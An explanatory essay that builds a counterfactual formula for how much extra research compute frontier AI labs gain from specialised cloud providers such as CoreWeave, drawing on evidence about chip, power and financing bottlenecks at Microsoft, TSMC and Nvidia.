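# How compute supply from specialised cloud providers affects the pace of frontier AI development

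## Background: frontier labs, cloud providers and the chips between them

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Frontier labs are the small group of companies that develop the most capable models. Two of the biggest, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all their compute. Much of it comes from general cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and some comes from specialised providers, or neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe. Neoclouds' main business is renting out AI chips, and they build no frontier models.

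Specialised providers have grown quickly. CoreWeave, the largest, had about 70 megawatts of power supplying running chips at the end of 2023 and more than 850 two years later, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The trade outlet The Energy Mag put the figure at 1.5 gigawatts by the middle of 2026. This growth may speed up frontier AI, but the growth alone does not show that it does. Without these providers, somebody else might have bought the same chips. A bank or a start-up might be using them, and a lab that does get them might use them to answer customers' questions instead of for research.

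### What labs use compute for

Before a lab uses a new idea in a large training run, its researchers train small models to see how a change in data, design or method behaves and how the result is likely to shift at a larger size. They also use chips to produce synthetic data, meaning text or worked problems that one model generates for training later models. In the large training run itself, thousands of chips work together, typically for weeks or months, to set the parameters of a model that the lab means to release. Running the released model to answer customers' requests, which is called inference, also takes chip time. The amount grows with the number of customers and how much each of them asks for.

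The research group Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The estimate relies on press reports and covers one company in one year. But the total is ten times the spending on final runs, so those runs would still be a minority even if the figures were well off. It therefore makes sense to count experiments and training runs together as research compute.

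Much of the same hardware can do all of this work. CoreWeave advertises its infrastructure as "fungible" across training and inference, so a customer can move capacity from one to the other as its needs change. But when customer demand surges, customers and researchers compete for the same machines. Anthropic ran short in early 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80 times, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers ran into usage limits. That May, Anthropic took over an entire SpaceX data centre and announced the deal together with higher limits, including a doubled five-hour allowance on its coding tool for paying subscribers. The visible benefit of that capacity went to customers, though it may also have freed up machines for research.

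### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reported.

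Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' very large computing fleets, but those fleets also serve advertising, other internal work and, in Google's case, outside cloud customers. SpaceXAI uses data centres that SpaceX owns.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the hyperscalers, very large general cloud or internet companies for which AI chips are one of many businesses. Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, Trainium and TPU respectively. Anthropic uses both, along with chips from Nvidia, the main supplier to everyone else.

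A hyperscaler's interests can conflict with those of the labs it supplies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also buy its models, supply its compute and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A provider with no frontier model has less reason to do that, which is probably part of its appeal. Anthropic has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, which relies mostly on leasing rather than ownership. Partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

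Hyperscalers also rent compute from specialised providers. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month with such providers in 2024, and CoreWeave counts several hyperscalers as both competitors and customers. One company can therefore own a chip, a second can rent it and resell its use, and a third can run the model, which makes it harder to say whose compute it is.

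### How a specialised provider works

Becher (2025), in *AI's Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush*, recounts that many of these firms began in cryptocurrency mining and moved into renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. A shortage of GPUs created the opportunity. According to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*, hyperscalers had secured most of the supply, and start-ups and research labs could not get capacity as fast as they wanted it. Chipmakers helped the newcomers because they wanted more buyers and more competition among buyers. McKinsey counts over 100 specialised providers worldwide, of which ten to fifteen operate at meaningful scale in the United States. In 2024, Patel and Nishball named four giants (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda) and described many smaller firms, most of which had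 fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not installed any yet.

Large customers tend to sign contracts before the hardware is in place. CoreWeave's customers generally commit to a set amount of capacity over several years on take-or-pay terms, which oblige them to pay for the whole period whether or not they use the chips. These contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025. CoreWeave also sells on demand to customers who want no commitment. By the third quarter of 2026 it had a backlog of about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Take-or-pay contracts put the risk of weak demand on the buyer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic owes billions to its suppliers while its own customers can leave at any time.

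The provider then borrows against the contract. According to Lockwood's public notes on CoreWeave, the company borrows to buy GPUs for a particular customer and pledges both the GPUs and the customer's contract as security. It draws the money in stages as building proceeds, which is why the loan is called a "delayed draw term loan", and the customer's payments clear the debt by the time the contract ends. The lender therefore mainly has to judge whether the customer will keep paying. Unlike hyperscalers, specialised providers cannot fund most of their building with cash from other businesses. Customers have recently begun to fill part of this gap by paying in advance. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that CoreWeave took in $2.1 billion of customer advances in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operations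 generated in cash.

Once the provider has the money, it buys chips, mostly from Nvidia. In 2024, Patel and Nishball put the price of a server with eight H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, at about $270,000. A modest cluster of 1,024 chips needed 128 of these servers, so it cost roughly $35 million before networking.

The chips then need a building with enough electricity and cooling. CoreWeave leases most of its buildings and has started to construct some itself. It reports active power, which feeds running chips now, separately from contracted power, which it has secured for later. At the end of 2025 it had over 850 megawatts active and about 3.1 gigawatts contracted. The Energy Mag put the figures at 1.5 gigawatts active and about 3.7 gigawatts contracted by mid-2026. Only active power can be used to train models, though headlines often quote the larger contracted figure.

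Last, the provider hands the machines over and collects rent. In the simplest arrangement, "bare metal", the customer gets the servers and installs its own software; CoreWeave also sells tools for scheduling jobs, storing data and replacing faulty machines. Margins on bare metal are thin once the chips' depreciation is included. In McKinsey's worked example for a single Nvidia B200, the gross margin is about 65 per cent, but the operating profit after depreciation is about 8 per cent, assuming no debt. If the provider rents out less than 80 per cent of its capacity, returns flatline. McKinsey also expects the hourly price of that chip to halve within five years. A provider therefore wants a long contract before it orders anything, and most of its large projects probably follow the demand of a few buyers who can credibly promise five years of rent.

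SpaceX rents chips to rivals, but it is not a specialised provider because it also trains a frontier model, Grok. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic took over, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and draws more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). The notice period makes the deal very different from a five-year take-or-pay contract, because SpaceX could take the chips back for its own research in about three months. Google also rents from SpaceX.

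### Measuring capacity

Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, comes to about 0.66 H100e. Epoch AI put the world total at around 20 million H100e in May 2026.

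The H100e measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. It is a decent yardstick for research compute but a rougher one for inference, because how well a chip serves a model to customers also depends on its memory and on how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that compares chips on those factors as well.

The other common measure is electrical power, which companies disclose more readily than chip counts. They report it in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, enough for roughly 800,000 average American homes). Converting power into compute requires knowing which chips use it. The per-chip figures below come from Epoch AI's documentation and include each chip's share of the surrounding servers and network.

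| Chip | Watts per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 871 | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

A gigawatt of GB200s thus provides about 75 per cent more compute than a gigawatt of H100s. Real fleets contain a mix of chips. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e (90 per cent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), or a little over 900,000 per gigawatt.

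"A gigawatt" may also mean either the power that reaches the computing equipment or the power that the whole site draws, including cooling. Epoch AI allows for a ratio of site power to computing power from 1.1 to 1.7. At a ratio of 1.3, a one-gigawatt site has about 770 megawatts for its computers.

### Two opposed claims

One view is that specialised providers speed up frontier development. Labs are short of compute, as Anthropic's trouble in 2026 showed, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* calls the growth of compute for training and research "a crucial ingredient" in better AI. If providers switch on chips that would otherwise not be running, and labs can use them, researchers can try more ideas and train larger models, and the next advance comes sooner. The size of the effect is roughly the product of how far each of these steps holds, so one weak step is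 enough to make it small.

The contrary view is that plentiful compute for rent weakens the reason to do frontier research. When a product is commoditised, buyers see little difference between sellers, who then compete on price and earn thin margins. McKinsey already describes bare-metal chip rental as "inherently commoditized". If anyone can rent good chips cheaply, a lab cannot stay ahead by having machines that its rivals lack. Epoch AI also argues that, because most research compute goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. A lab that expects this has less to gain from paying for discoveries and might do better to use its chips to serve customers.

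This second argument, though, holds only if chips and copying are both cheap, and those are separate conditions. It also depends on labs easing off when their lead is short. Epoch AI concludes nearly the opposite, that a company whose models stop improving will struggle to keep its advantage and so is under pressure to keep building better ones or to offer better services around them.

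## What to compare: the world with and without the new capacity

CoreWeave's effect on frontier labs is the difference between the compute the labs have and the compute they would have had on the same date if CoreWeave had built nothing. The company's growth from about 70 megawatts to more than 850 doesn't measure this effect, because it only compares CoreWeave with itself at an earlier date. Nobody can observe how much compute the labs would have had without CoreWeave, so anyone estimating the effect has to state what that amount would have been. Two people with identical data can reach very different answers if they assume different alternatives.

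Government economists face this problem whenever they ask what a subsidy achieved. The British Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) gives the example of an area where, with a programme in place, employment is expected to rise by 12,000 jobs over ten years, from 8,000 to 20,000. If employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, the programme adds only 5,000 jobs, but if it would have fallen to 5,000, the programme adds 15,000, more than the visible increase. The British government has since withdrawn the guide as out of date, but its current guidance on public spending, *The Green Book (2026)*, uses the same comparison. It also warns that business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", because people and organisations would still pursue their aims by other means. Without CoreWeave, for example, OpenAI would still have wanted chips and Nvidia would still have wanted to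 sell them.

### The formula

Suppose a specialised provider runs capacity S, in H100-equivalents, and frontier labs use a share f of it. With the provider, the labs get f × S.

Now take the provider away. Some of its chips would not have been running anywhere, perhaps because no other company had a building with enough power for them. They make up the additional share, a. The rest, (1 − a) × S, would have run in somebody else's data centre, and frontier labs would have used some share of those chips too. Call that share f₀. It can differ from f, because another owner might have had different customers. Without the provider, the labs would therefore have had f₀ × (1 − a) × S. Subtracting this from f × S gives

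**labs' gain = S × [f − (1 − a) × f₀]**

In a hypothetical case, a provider runs 100,000 H100e, 40 per cent of which would not exist without it, and labs use half of all the chips whoever owns them. The labs have 50,000 H100e with the provider. Without it, they would have half of the remaining 60,000, or 30,000. They therefore gain 20,000, although the provider would announce 100,000 and someone counting only the labs' contracts would get 50,000.

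The Homes and Communities Agency's method works the same way. In its example of housing for key workers, 50 homes would have been built without the project, but key workers would have lived in only 20 of them, so the appraiser subtracts 20. Similarly, an analyst would subtract only the labs' share of the chips that would have run elsewhere. Subtracting all of those chips would understate the gain.

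Measuring f takes some care because the customer named in the contract may not be the one that gains compute. The same guide notes that a housing project can help its target group by "freeing up" homes elsewhere. Similarly, if a hyperscaler moves its own work onto a specialised provider's machines and rents the data centre it has vacated to a lab, the lab gains compute without ever dealing with the provider. Ideally, f would count that capacity as going to the lab.

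### Checking it on simple cases

The table uses made-up values throughout, with S at 100,000 H100e.

| Case | a | f | f₀ | Labs' compute with provider | Labs' compute without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All additional | 1 | 0.5 | any | 50,000 | 0 | +50,000 |
| None additional, same users | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| None additional, labs would have had more | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50,000 | 80,000 | −30,000 |
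| None additional, labs would have had nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | +50,000 |

If all the capacity is additional, the labs gain the full f × S. If none of it is additional, they gain nothing, because the same users would have rented the chips from another provider.

The third row shows how a new provider can slow frontier development. Suppose a hyperscaler with a large lab contract would have bought the same chips and let labs use 80 per cent of them. The specialised provider buys them instead and rents half to banks, universities and start-ups, so the labs get less compute than they would have had. In the last row, the total number of chips is also unchanged, but labs gain 50,000 H100e because those chips would otherwise have gone entirely to other users. The comparison therefore has to consider who would have used the chips, as well as whether they would have run anyway.

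Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive nearly the same formula for oil. They ask how much emissions fall when somebody retires an oil field, given that other producers respond by pumping more. They also rearrange it to separate the change in total oil use from the difference between cleaner and dirtier barrels. The same rearrangement works for chips:

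**labs' gain = S × [a × f + (1 − a) × (f − f₀)]**

The first term is the labs' use of capacity that is new to the world. The second is the change in the labs' compute from moving existing capacity between users. If a is 0.4, f is 0.5 and f₀ is 0.8, the labs gain 20,000 H100e from new capacity and lose 18,000 from the reallocation, for a net gain of 2,000. They lose compute overall whenever a is below 1 − f/f₀, which is 0.375 for these values of f and f₀.

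The perverse result is rare for oil. Emissions fell in nearly 99 per cent of the 1.53 million simulations that Prest and colleagues ran, and the exceptions mostly involved much dirtier oil replacing relatively clean oil. This is not much reassurance about chips, because every barrel of oil causes some emissions, whereas a provider's frontier share can be anything from zero to one.

### From compute to research compute

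Labs will use some of their extra machines to serve customers. Multiplying the gain by the research share r leaves the part that goes to research, and dividing by R, the labs' existing research compute, turns it into a proportional rise:

**rise in research compute = r × S × [f − (1 − a) × f₀] ÷ R**

If the gain is 20,000 H100e, half of it goes to research, and existing research compute is 1 million H100e, then research compute rises by 1 per cent.

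The research share applies to the extra machines, and it may differ from the share of the lab's whole fleet that does research. A lab that is turning customers away might use nearly all of a new data centre for inference even if half of its older machines run experiments. R has to be measured when the new capacity starts running, not when it is announced. If the labs' research compute doubles while the provider is building, the rise in this example is 0.5 per cent.

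How much time extra research compute saves depends on the research elasticity, so a 1 per cent increase does not necessarily make research 1 per cent faster.

### Choices the estimator has to make

The formula gives different answers for one provider and for the whole sector, even when every chip is the same. Suppose two providers want a region's only site with enough power. If either one disappeared, the other would take the site, so each has an additional share of zero. If both disappeared, the site would stay empty. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) makes this point with Newton and Leibniz. Either would have invented calculus without the other, so by this test neither made any difference. Separate estimates for CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe therefore may not add up to the effect of all three.

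Sempere's preferred remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result among the participants and credits Newton and Leibniz with half each. The rule is a reasonable way to share credit, but it does not describe what would have happened in a particular alternative, which is what matters here. Someone deciding whether to finance one company should remove that company from the comparison and leave its competitors in place. Someone estimating whether the growth of specialised providers speeds up frontier AI should remove the growth of the whole sector. The additional share will probably be higher in the sector-wide comparison, because fewer companies remain to buy the chips.

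The comparison also depends on the time horizon. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the supply of AI chips takes about two years to adjust. It cites a study of 635 chip-factory projects, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. Over a few months, then, the number of chips is nearly fixed, and one buyer's order may displace another's. The think tank IFP uses a similar test to judge whether selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. It asks whether the two sets of orders compete for the same manufacturing inputs, whether any of those inputs is scarce, and where those inputs would otherwise have gone. The same questions apply equally to a specialised provider's order.

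Over several years, the additional share could rise, because extra orders can pay for new factories, or fall, because competitors have time to build what the missing provider would have built. Some of the effect may only be a matter of timing. If a provider opens a data centre one year before someone else would have, its additional share is 1 in the first year and 0 afterwards, which averages 0.2 over five years.

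Prest and colleagues calculate the replaced share, which corresponds to 1 − a, from two elasticities, the percentage by which other suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent and the percentage by which buyers cut back. The replaced share is the first divided by the sum of the two, so if both are 0.5, other suppliers replace half of the lost output. They use long-run elasticities because storage lets the market shift oil between periods over a fairly long time.

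Results can depend heavily on these inputs. In *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure*, Davis (2014) interviewed Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, two researchers who had estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the proposed pipeline would add 0.6 barrels to world consumption. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, objected that the estimate relied on a supply elasticity of 0.13. When the researchers raised the elasticity to 0.6 in a sensitivity test, the effect fell by more than half.

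The oil calculation doesn't transfer directly to chips, though, because retiring an oil field removes oil, while removing a cloud provider removes a buyer of chips. If chips are the bottleneck, somebody else buys them and the additional share is low. The share is high if powered buildings are the bottleneck and nobody else can supply them.

The estimator also has to decide whose compute to count. Suppose the extra 10,000 H100e of research compute in the earlier example all goes to one lab that previously had 100,000. That lab's research compute rises by 10 per cent, while the total across all the labs rises by 1 per cent. The lab's next model may come noticeably sooner if it is in the lead, but the extra compute may only help it catch up if it is in fifth place. The leading lab's compute is probably the better predictor of when the next advance arrives, but the total is more informative if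 labs try different ideas and learn from one another's results. Whichever the estimator picks, f, f₀, r and R must all refer to the same lab or group of labs.

Finally, a one-off addition of compute matters less as the labs grow, unlike a lasting increase in their growth rate. Suppose the labs' research compute would double every year without the provider. An extra 10,000 H100e on top of 1 million is 1 per cent at first, 0.5 per cent a year later and about 0.1 per cent after three years. The provider's contribution would have to double every year to keep the labs 1 per cent ahead of where they would be without it. For that lead to widen, the labs' total compute would have to more than double each year. If it multiplied by 2.02 each year, the labs would be 1 per cent ahead after one year, about 5 per cent after five and about 10 per cent after ten.

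### Indirect effects

The formula covers the direct effect, which is who uses these machines and who would have used them otherwise. It leaves out how everyone else responds. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) discusses the general problem in economics, where a small trial can be a poor guide to a large programme because people also react to one another's responses. These reactions are probably negligible for one small provider, but for a whole sector they could be larger than the direct effect.

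New capacity also tends to lower chip rental prices, which changes who uses all other rented chips. Labs might rent more of them, or start-ups that could not afford them before might. Prices need separate treatment because they affect far more machines than S. In the Keystone case, the US State Department ignored the effect on oil prices and estimated that the pipeline would add 1 to 27 million tonnes of emissions a year. Davis reports that including this effect widened the range to between virtually nothing and 110 million. An estimate of a that comes from supply and demand elasticities already includes other suppliers' response to prices, so adding that response again would double count it.

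The formula also leaves out the effect of rivals. It gives no weight to the capacity that frontier labs do not use, (1 − f) × S, but a developer behind the frontier can use that capacity to train a competing model. This may take customers and revenue from the leading labs, which could slow them down, or it may push them to release their own models sooner. Judging which effect is stronger requires evidence about how labs behave when competitors get closer, which chip counts do not provide.

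Labs' incentives could matter even more, because they can change how labs use the machines they already have. Suppose labs have 2 million H100e and use half for research. If a provider supplies another 20,000 and the research share stays the same, research gains 10,000. But if cheap, widely available compute led labs to lower that share to 49 per cent across their whole fleet, they would have 989,800 H100e for research, about 10,000 fewer than without the provider. If competition led them to raise it to 51 per cent instead, they would have about 30,000 more than without the provider, three times the direct gain.

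## How much of the new capacity is additional: chips, powered buildings and finance

A working AI data centre needs chips, a building with electricity and cooling, and money to pay for both. The scarcest of these across the industry limits how much compute can run, so a specialised provider raises the total only if it adds to the supply of that input. We can therefore estimate the additional share, a, without guessing every rival's plans.

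Suppose that factories make 10 million H100e of chips in a year, but the powered buildings that open that year have room for only 9 million, so the other million goes into storage. A provider then opens a site with room for 500,000, which nobody else would have opened. All of its chips would otherwise have stayed in storage, so a is 1. If the site has room for 1.5 million instead, 1 million come from storage and the other 500,000 would otherwise have gone into other companies' data centres, so a falls to two-thirds. If existing buildings already had room for 11 million, a would be zero however quickly the provider built.

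Chips depend on several scarce inputs. A foundry, a factory that makes other companies' designs, produces the processor. Other firms supply high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. A shortage of any of these limits the supply of finished chips, and a cloud provider cannot relieve such a shortage in the short run.

Finance works more like buildings. If developers have sites and can get chips but cannot raise the cash, a borrower who reaches new lenders adds to total capacity. But the input that one provider lacks may not be the one that the industry lacks. If a small provider needs a loan when chips are short everywhere, the loan would let it grow only by taking chips that another buyer would have had.

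### The likeliest alternative buyer

If CoreWeave had not bought its chips, a hyperscaler probably would have, because the five hyperscalers bought roughly three-quarters of the new chips between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from its records of chip purchases that their share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. If the world's stock had only tripled over that period, they would have taken 75 per cent of the increase. It tripled in 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so their share of the increase was between 71 and 75 per cent.

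The other 29 per cent belongs to everyone else, including Chinese companies and SpaceX, so specialised providers must own well under that. CoreWeave's 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 would hold about 590,000 H100e if every chip were an H100, and just over a million if every chip were a GB200. That is 3 to 5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by then.

These are records of purchases, so a chip in a warehouse counts the same as one that is training a model. The hyperscalers' rising share shows that specialised providers did not grow by displacing them from the market as a whole. It does not show how much of the new capacity is additional, because without the specialised providers the hyperscalers might have owned 75 or 80 per cent of an equally large total.

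Hyperscalers could certainly have afforded this capacity. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reported that Microsoft alone spent $45.2 billion in the three months to September 2026. CoreWeave planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in the whole of 2026, according to EconoTimes. At least until recently, hyperscalers were limited by the supply of chips or of places to put them.

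### How long each input takes to supply

The share of new capacity that is additional also depends on how quickly someone else could have supplied what the provider did. Epoch AI has estimated the delay at each scale of investment by an AI lab.

| What the lab has to do | Investment | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
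| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Individual projects vary a lot around these figures. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four or five years. Construction accounts for about three years of the long delay for a new chip factory, judging by the Arizona plant of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. Permits and preparation add to that. Even upgrading an existing factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for the machines.

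A lab can rent compute at short notice only because another company started building a year or two earlier. Specialised providers are therefore hard to replace over a short period. If CoreWeave's data centres all closed tomorrow, nobody could open equivalent ones within a few months. But the right comparison for measuring additional capacity is a world in which CoreWeave had never existed and its rivals had had years to look for sites. Estimates based on lead times therefore tend to overstate the additional share unless they allow for what rivals would have started building in the meantime.

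Some of the delay comes after the chips arrive. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install before it earned money, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Epoch AI uses such figures to estimate that, of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation typically takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The difference of four million is several times CoreWeave's entire fleet. The gap between chips sold and chips running is not all idle hardware, because a chipmaker may record a sale to a server manufacturer before any cloud company has received the machine.

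Even when chip supply is the limit, a small share of a provider's capacity is additional if it installs chips quickly. If it gets a chip running one month after delivery, and the buyer it displaced would have taken six months, the chip does five extra months of work. The additional share, *a*, is then about 0.08 over five years and about 0.45 over the first year alone.

### Microsoft's missing buildings

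In late 2025 Microsoft had chips that it could not switch on. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that they were "sitting in inventory", according to TechRadar. He said the problem was a lack of power and "warm shells", not the supply of chips. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that a shell is an empty data-centre building that already has power and water. Executives rarely volunteer that expensive hardware is idle, so this is fairly good evidence that buildings were the limit at Microsoft. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because Nvidia could have sent its next batch to other companies if they had space.

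CIO Dive reported that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in the same period that Azure, the company's cloud business, was short of capacity and expected to stay short until at least the end of its financial year in June 2026. Microsoft planned to raise its AI capacity by more than 80 per cent in a year and roughly double its data-centre footprint in two years, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. It also rented capacity from specialised providers, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Chronoscale, IREN, Lambda and Nscale, according to CNBC. A buyer that could open the same space just as soon itself would have little reason to pay these companies' margins, so the renting supports Nadella's account.

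Signing a lease doesn't create a grid connection, and CoreWeave's landlords could in principle have let their buildings to Microsoft directly. Only what the provider contributed beyond the lease is additional, for example by committing to a site before any customer had signed, or by converting a cryptocurrency mine that already had power. Nobody seems to have measured how often a hyperscaler would have taken the same site at the same date. Hyperscalers probably would have done so quite often, at least for large sites near good transmission lines.

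Microsoft was still short of capacity in the middle of 2026, although its own construction had helped. It added a gigawatt in the quarter to June and had doubled its capacity in two years (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In June it turned to Amazon's cloud for extra capacity for GitHub, its code-hosting service (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*). In July its own assistant, Copilot, was getting chips ahead of Azure's customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). Neither episode shows whether the shortage was of chips or buildings, and GitHub needs plenty of ordinary computing as well as AI chips.

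The mix of Microsoft's capital spending is more informative. Short-lived assets, mostly processors, made up about half of it in the quarter to September 2025 and about three-quarters a year later. The rise is what we would expect if Microsoft had finished many buildings and was now filling them. But accounting explains some of the change, because Microsoft has started to class more of its future data-centre leases as operating leases. These don't count as capital spending, so short-lived assets make up a larger share of the total.

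*Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's capital spending in the September 2026 quarter fell short of its forecast of more than $50 billion. Specialised providers had delivered capacity late, and Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews in *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Microsoft could have moved its spending to equivalent sites if any had been ready, and apparently it didn't, so the providers' buildings were hard to replace over a few months. The delays didn't necessarily reduce the amount of compute running worldwide, because the chips meant for those buildings may have gone to another customer.

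The providers did not always cause the delays. IREN blamed a delay in its revenue on a customer's design revision as well as on suppliers' schedules, and CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment for IREN's capacity. IREN's Texas site could finish weeks or months late, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026).

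### TSMC's shortage of chips

A year after Nadella's remark, chips looked like the tighter limit. TSMC said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded what it could supply, even after it had checked whether customers would have the electricity, data centres and money to use the chips. These checks matter because cloud companies can order far more chips than they have room for. TSMC had also sent a team to the United States to look at power and construction there, and it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*.

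TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, and Asian chip shares were falling on the day it spoke. But it also pays for any factory that customers turn out not to need, so it has good reason to check their plans honestly. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, was also more guarded than the forecast for 2027 suggests. He said the gap was still large, but he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

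However, Global Data Center Hub still called power the bottleneck in November 2026. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Crusoe had more than six gigawatts under contract, of which about one was running. At WhiteFiber, a smaller provider, work on electrical switchgear interrupted billing for the first 20 megawatts of a site.

Individual sites often run late because their buildings aren't ready, even when chips limit the total supply. In a chip shortage, Nvidia can send the machines meant for a late hall to one that is ready, so the delay barely changes the total. This is less true of equipment that has already shipped or that the supplier has configured for one site. It seems likely, then, that powered buildings were the main limit in late 2025 and chips were by late 2026, with many local exceptions in both years. A gigawatt of rented capacity that opened in 2025 therefore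 probably added more to the world's compute than one that opened a year later.

### Why Nvidia backs its smaller customers

When chips are short, Nvidia's choice of customers matters more than how much any provider wants to build. Nvidia does not publish how it divides its output, so its motives are easier to document than its decisions. It wants more buyers, and it also has to consider that Amazon and Google need fewer Nvidia chips as they install more of their own, whereas CoreWeave has no chip of its own. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for firms that widen its market beyond the big technology companies.

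*AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, as of its July 2026 quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, and had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI cloud providers. Most of the total is the maximum Nvidia might owe rather than money it has paid. Some of the guarantees require Nvidia to pay a landlord the rent if the tenant defaults, and others require it to buy computing capacity.

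DoNews' *Neocloud这堵快塌的墙，黄仁勋扶，马斯克推* (2026) describes several of Nvidia's deals with specialised cloud providers. Until 2032, Nvidia will buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers, under a September 2025 agreement initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026, with a joint plan for more than five gigawatts by 2030, and another $2 billion in Nebius that March. In August it disclosed that it also guarantees some providers a minimum revenue so that banks will lend to them. In return, it receives a share of the rent above that minimum, in addition to its income from selling the chips.

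These arrangements cover costs or risks that lenders won't take on. A bank may finance only part of a project, so the provider needs equity for the rest. If lenders covered a hypothetical 80 per cent of the cost, $2 billion of equity from Nvidia would support $10 billion of building. A guaranteed rent makes the loan safer.

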